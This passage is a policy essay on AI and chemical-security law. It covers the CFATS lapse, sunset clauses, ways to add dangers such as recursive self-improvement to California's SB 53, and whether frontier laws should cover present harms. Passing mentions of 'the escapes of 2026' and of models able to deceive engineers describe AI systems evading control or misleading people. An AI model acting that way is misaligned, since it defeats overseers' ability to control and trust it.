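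The programme's previous renewal became law only a day before the deadline, as HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire* reported. In July 2023 Representative Frank Pallone complained that renewal had come "down to the wire again". The House then voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill on July 26. The senators left for recess, and the programme's authority lapsed that week.

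Senator Rand Paul argued that the programme burdened businesses, kept new companies out of the industry and duplicated other federal rules. The last point has some support, since a 2021 GAO review cited by the Congressional Research Service found some duplicated requirements in six of the eight other programmes it examined. A supporter of renewal said in a floor speech recorded by Vote Smart that the dispute was really about "a completely unrelated bill" on the workings of Congress. None of these objections concerned officials using the programme for the wrong purpose.

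CISA immediately stopped enforcing the standards. Facilities no longer had to keep their security plans or report their holdings of dangerous chemicals. Four months later, *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) reported that inspections and terrorist watchlist checks had also ended. CISA had been inspecting 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. It had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. Murray estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals without CISA's knowledge.

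At the old rate, CISA would have carried out about 6,400 inspections between the lapse and December 2026, and would have found gaps during more than 2,000 of them. Some companies will have fixed problems on their own, so the number of gaps still open is unknown.

Murray, who ran the programme and wanted it back, went too far in writing that CISA would probably have identified someone with terrorist ties during those four months. The vetting scheme had found only a little over ten such people in about eight years, or roughly one every nine or ten months. At a steady rate, the chance of finding one in four months is a little over one in three. Over the whole period since the lapse, CISA would have expected to find about four.

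Congress still hasn't restored the programme. CISA offers voluntary help through ChemLock, but GAO found in September 2026 that CISA had cut back many of those services. The number of active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025. CISA had filled 96% of the posts in the year after the lapse, so the lapse did not directly cause that fall, but without a programme to run, CISA had a weaker case for keeping the staff when the cuts came.

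GAO also found that CISA had never assessed how the lapse affected security and no longer kept its old inspection data in a form that auditors could readily review. GAO recommended a voluntary scheme for checking staff against the watchlist, but the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, did not agree. The earlier vetting scheme had cost about $500,000 a year.

A sunset clause gives a law's strongest opponents more power, because they can end the law by delaying its renewal and don't need a majority to repeal it. It also lets a legislator use the programme as leverage for an unrelated demand, much as an official can use an investigation. A frontier developer that wanted to escape SB 53 would benefit from a renewal deadline.

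Sunset clauses have sometimes helped legislators rein in a power that officials had stretched beyond its original purpose. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let investigators obtain business records, and the government secretly relied on it to collect the phone records of most Americans. Congress renewed the section several times while the public knew nothing about this practice. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed it in 2013, and when the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Without good records of how a power is used, a sunset deadline may produce only another routine renewal.

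### Review without expiry

A compulsory review gives legislators much of the benefit of a sunset clause, but leaves the law in force if they do nothing. California has a small version of this in the Department of Technology's yearly advice on definitions, a duty that the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists with no end date. However, legislators can ignore a review, just as the Department of Homeland Security could reject GAO's advice. A law could require a public hearing within 60 days of an audit, followed by a recorded vote if the auditor finds that a power has been redirected. A later legislature could drop that rule, but it would have to do so openly.

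Expiry works better for single orders, as in the FRONTIER Act, because a missed deadline then affects one model and leaves the rest of the law in force. Investigations could also close automatically after 18 months unless the attorney general recorded a reason to continue, which would stop officials from using an old inquiry to pressure a company for years. A company might respond by stalling, so the 18-month period should pause while it is late in producing documents.

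New York could also make each reporting requirement that the new office adds by regulation expire after five years unless the office justifies it again. A failure to renew would then remove one requirement and leave the RAISE Act intact. This combination seems better than a general sunset clause for all the frontier laws, because the reporting duties and the power to enforce them should be permanent, while the most easily abused uses of that power should be temporary.

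### Adding a new danger

If officials can't stretch a law to cover new dangers, there has to be another way to expand it. Ziosi and colleagues name one danger that California will have to deal with, recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities might then increase very quickly. SB 53 covers any resulting disaster that meets its definition of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't list automated AI research as a danger in itself.

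The safest way to add a new danger to the law's scope is by statute, because elected members have to vote on it. California's legislature can do this quickly by passing an urgency statute, which under the state constitution takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it. But the legislature is out of session for part of the year, and a danger might need a response before members return.

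An agency can make rules faster than a legislature can amend a law. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. Giving an agency similar power over the list of dangers would be riskier, because officials could make demands about each new danger they added.

A temporary reporting rule could cover unlisted dangers between legislative sessions. A statute could provide: "The office may require reports of a danger not listed in this act if it could cause the deaths, injuries or damage that define a catastrophic risk. The requirement expires after 12 months." Officials could then collect information about automated research straight away, but couldn't penalise the research. If the legislature did nothing, the temporary rule would lapse and the rest of the act would stay in force. An official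 might use such a rule to pry into a disfavoured company's plans, so it should apply to all large developers, and the reports should be subject to the same limits on use as other safety reports.

Recommendations are the slowest way to change the law's scope and the hardest to abuse. California should extend the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations to cover the list of dangers. But SB 53 requires the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as this is consistent with the act's purposes. If a federal official raised the federal thresholds to help a favoured company, the department would be under some pressure to recommend the same change.

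### The case that a catastrophe-only law is too narrow

Many researchers and campaigners object to the narrow scope of these laws. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, argued that talk of hypothetical AI disasters distracted from harm that companies were already doing. On this view, a legislature should give people already being harmed priority over a possible catastrophe.

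Automated decision systems have already harmed many people. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a California hearing, describes a health-care system that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. A tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. A child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania was trained only on data from families on public programmes, so it sent investigators disproportionately to the poor. The paper called such harms concrete and common, and frontier risks speculative and remote "for the moment". The escapes of 2026 have made frontier risks look less remote, but they have not reduced the harm to those patients and families.

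The objection is strongest when it concerns harm to children. The chatbots in the lawsuits over suicide and self-harm run on frontier models, and the companies that make them already send safety documents to the state. It seems wasteful to employ AI specialists who are allowed to read about a model's ability to deceive engineers but not to ask how it talks to a 14-year-old. A company that is careless about one may well be careless about the other. Legislators also have limited time for AI, and some may feel they have dealt with it once they pass a frontier law.

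The best argument against adding discrimination to a frontier law is that such a law covers the wrong systems. The committee's paper mentions a tool for assessing criminal defendants that was trained on the records of just 452 people in Ohio. Such tools need a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, and they are misused by courts, landlords and employers. If California added discrimination to SB 53's list, the act would cover a biased answer from ChatGPT but miss almost every case in the paper. A law on automated decisions can cover the organisations that make those decisions, whatever software they use.

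That reply doesn't work for harm to children, because the same models are involved. The better argument here is that an office responsible for both would probably neglect catastrophic risks, as Biber's theory predicts, because cases about children have identifiable victims and get a lot of attention. The office would also have another subject to bargain over with the same few companies. And attorneys general have been able to sue OpenAI over harm to children under ordinary consumer law, without a frontier statute.

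Separate laws can also fit the problem more closely. In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. The federal FRONTIER Act would allow such laws. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would preserve state laws that protect minors, laws that apply generally, and rules on how organisations deploy and use AI.

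The separate laws may never pass, which would weaken this approach. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots. The same week he vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated decisions. People who want frontier laws to stay narrow should therefore support good laws on present harms, because an attorney general who has no suitable law for protecting a child will be tempted to misuse a frontier law.

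### Attempts to widen the laws in 2025 and 2026

Legislatures have so far been more willing to add duties to frontier laws than to extend them to new kinds of harm. Illinois added yearly audits to the Californian model, and California's two bills of September 2026 dealt with outside verification and a registry of auditors. OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor for serious incidents during testing would also add a duty rather than a new kind of harm, but it has not been adopted.

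Utah came closest to combining catastrophic risk with child safety. A 2026 bill, HB 286, would have required frontier developers to publish both a public-safety plan and a child-protection plan. The White House opposed it as contrary to the administration's AI policy, and the legislature adjourned in March without passing it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of whether legislators liked the combination.

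In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took the opposite course. They first released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, then introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Splitting the draft lets members vote on catastrophic risk separately from the rest, but the other parts may never get a vote.
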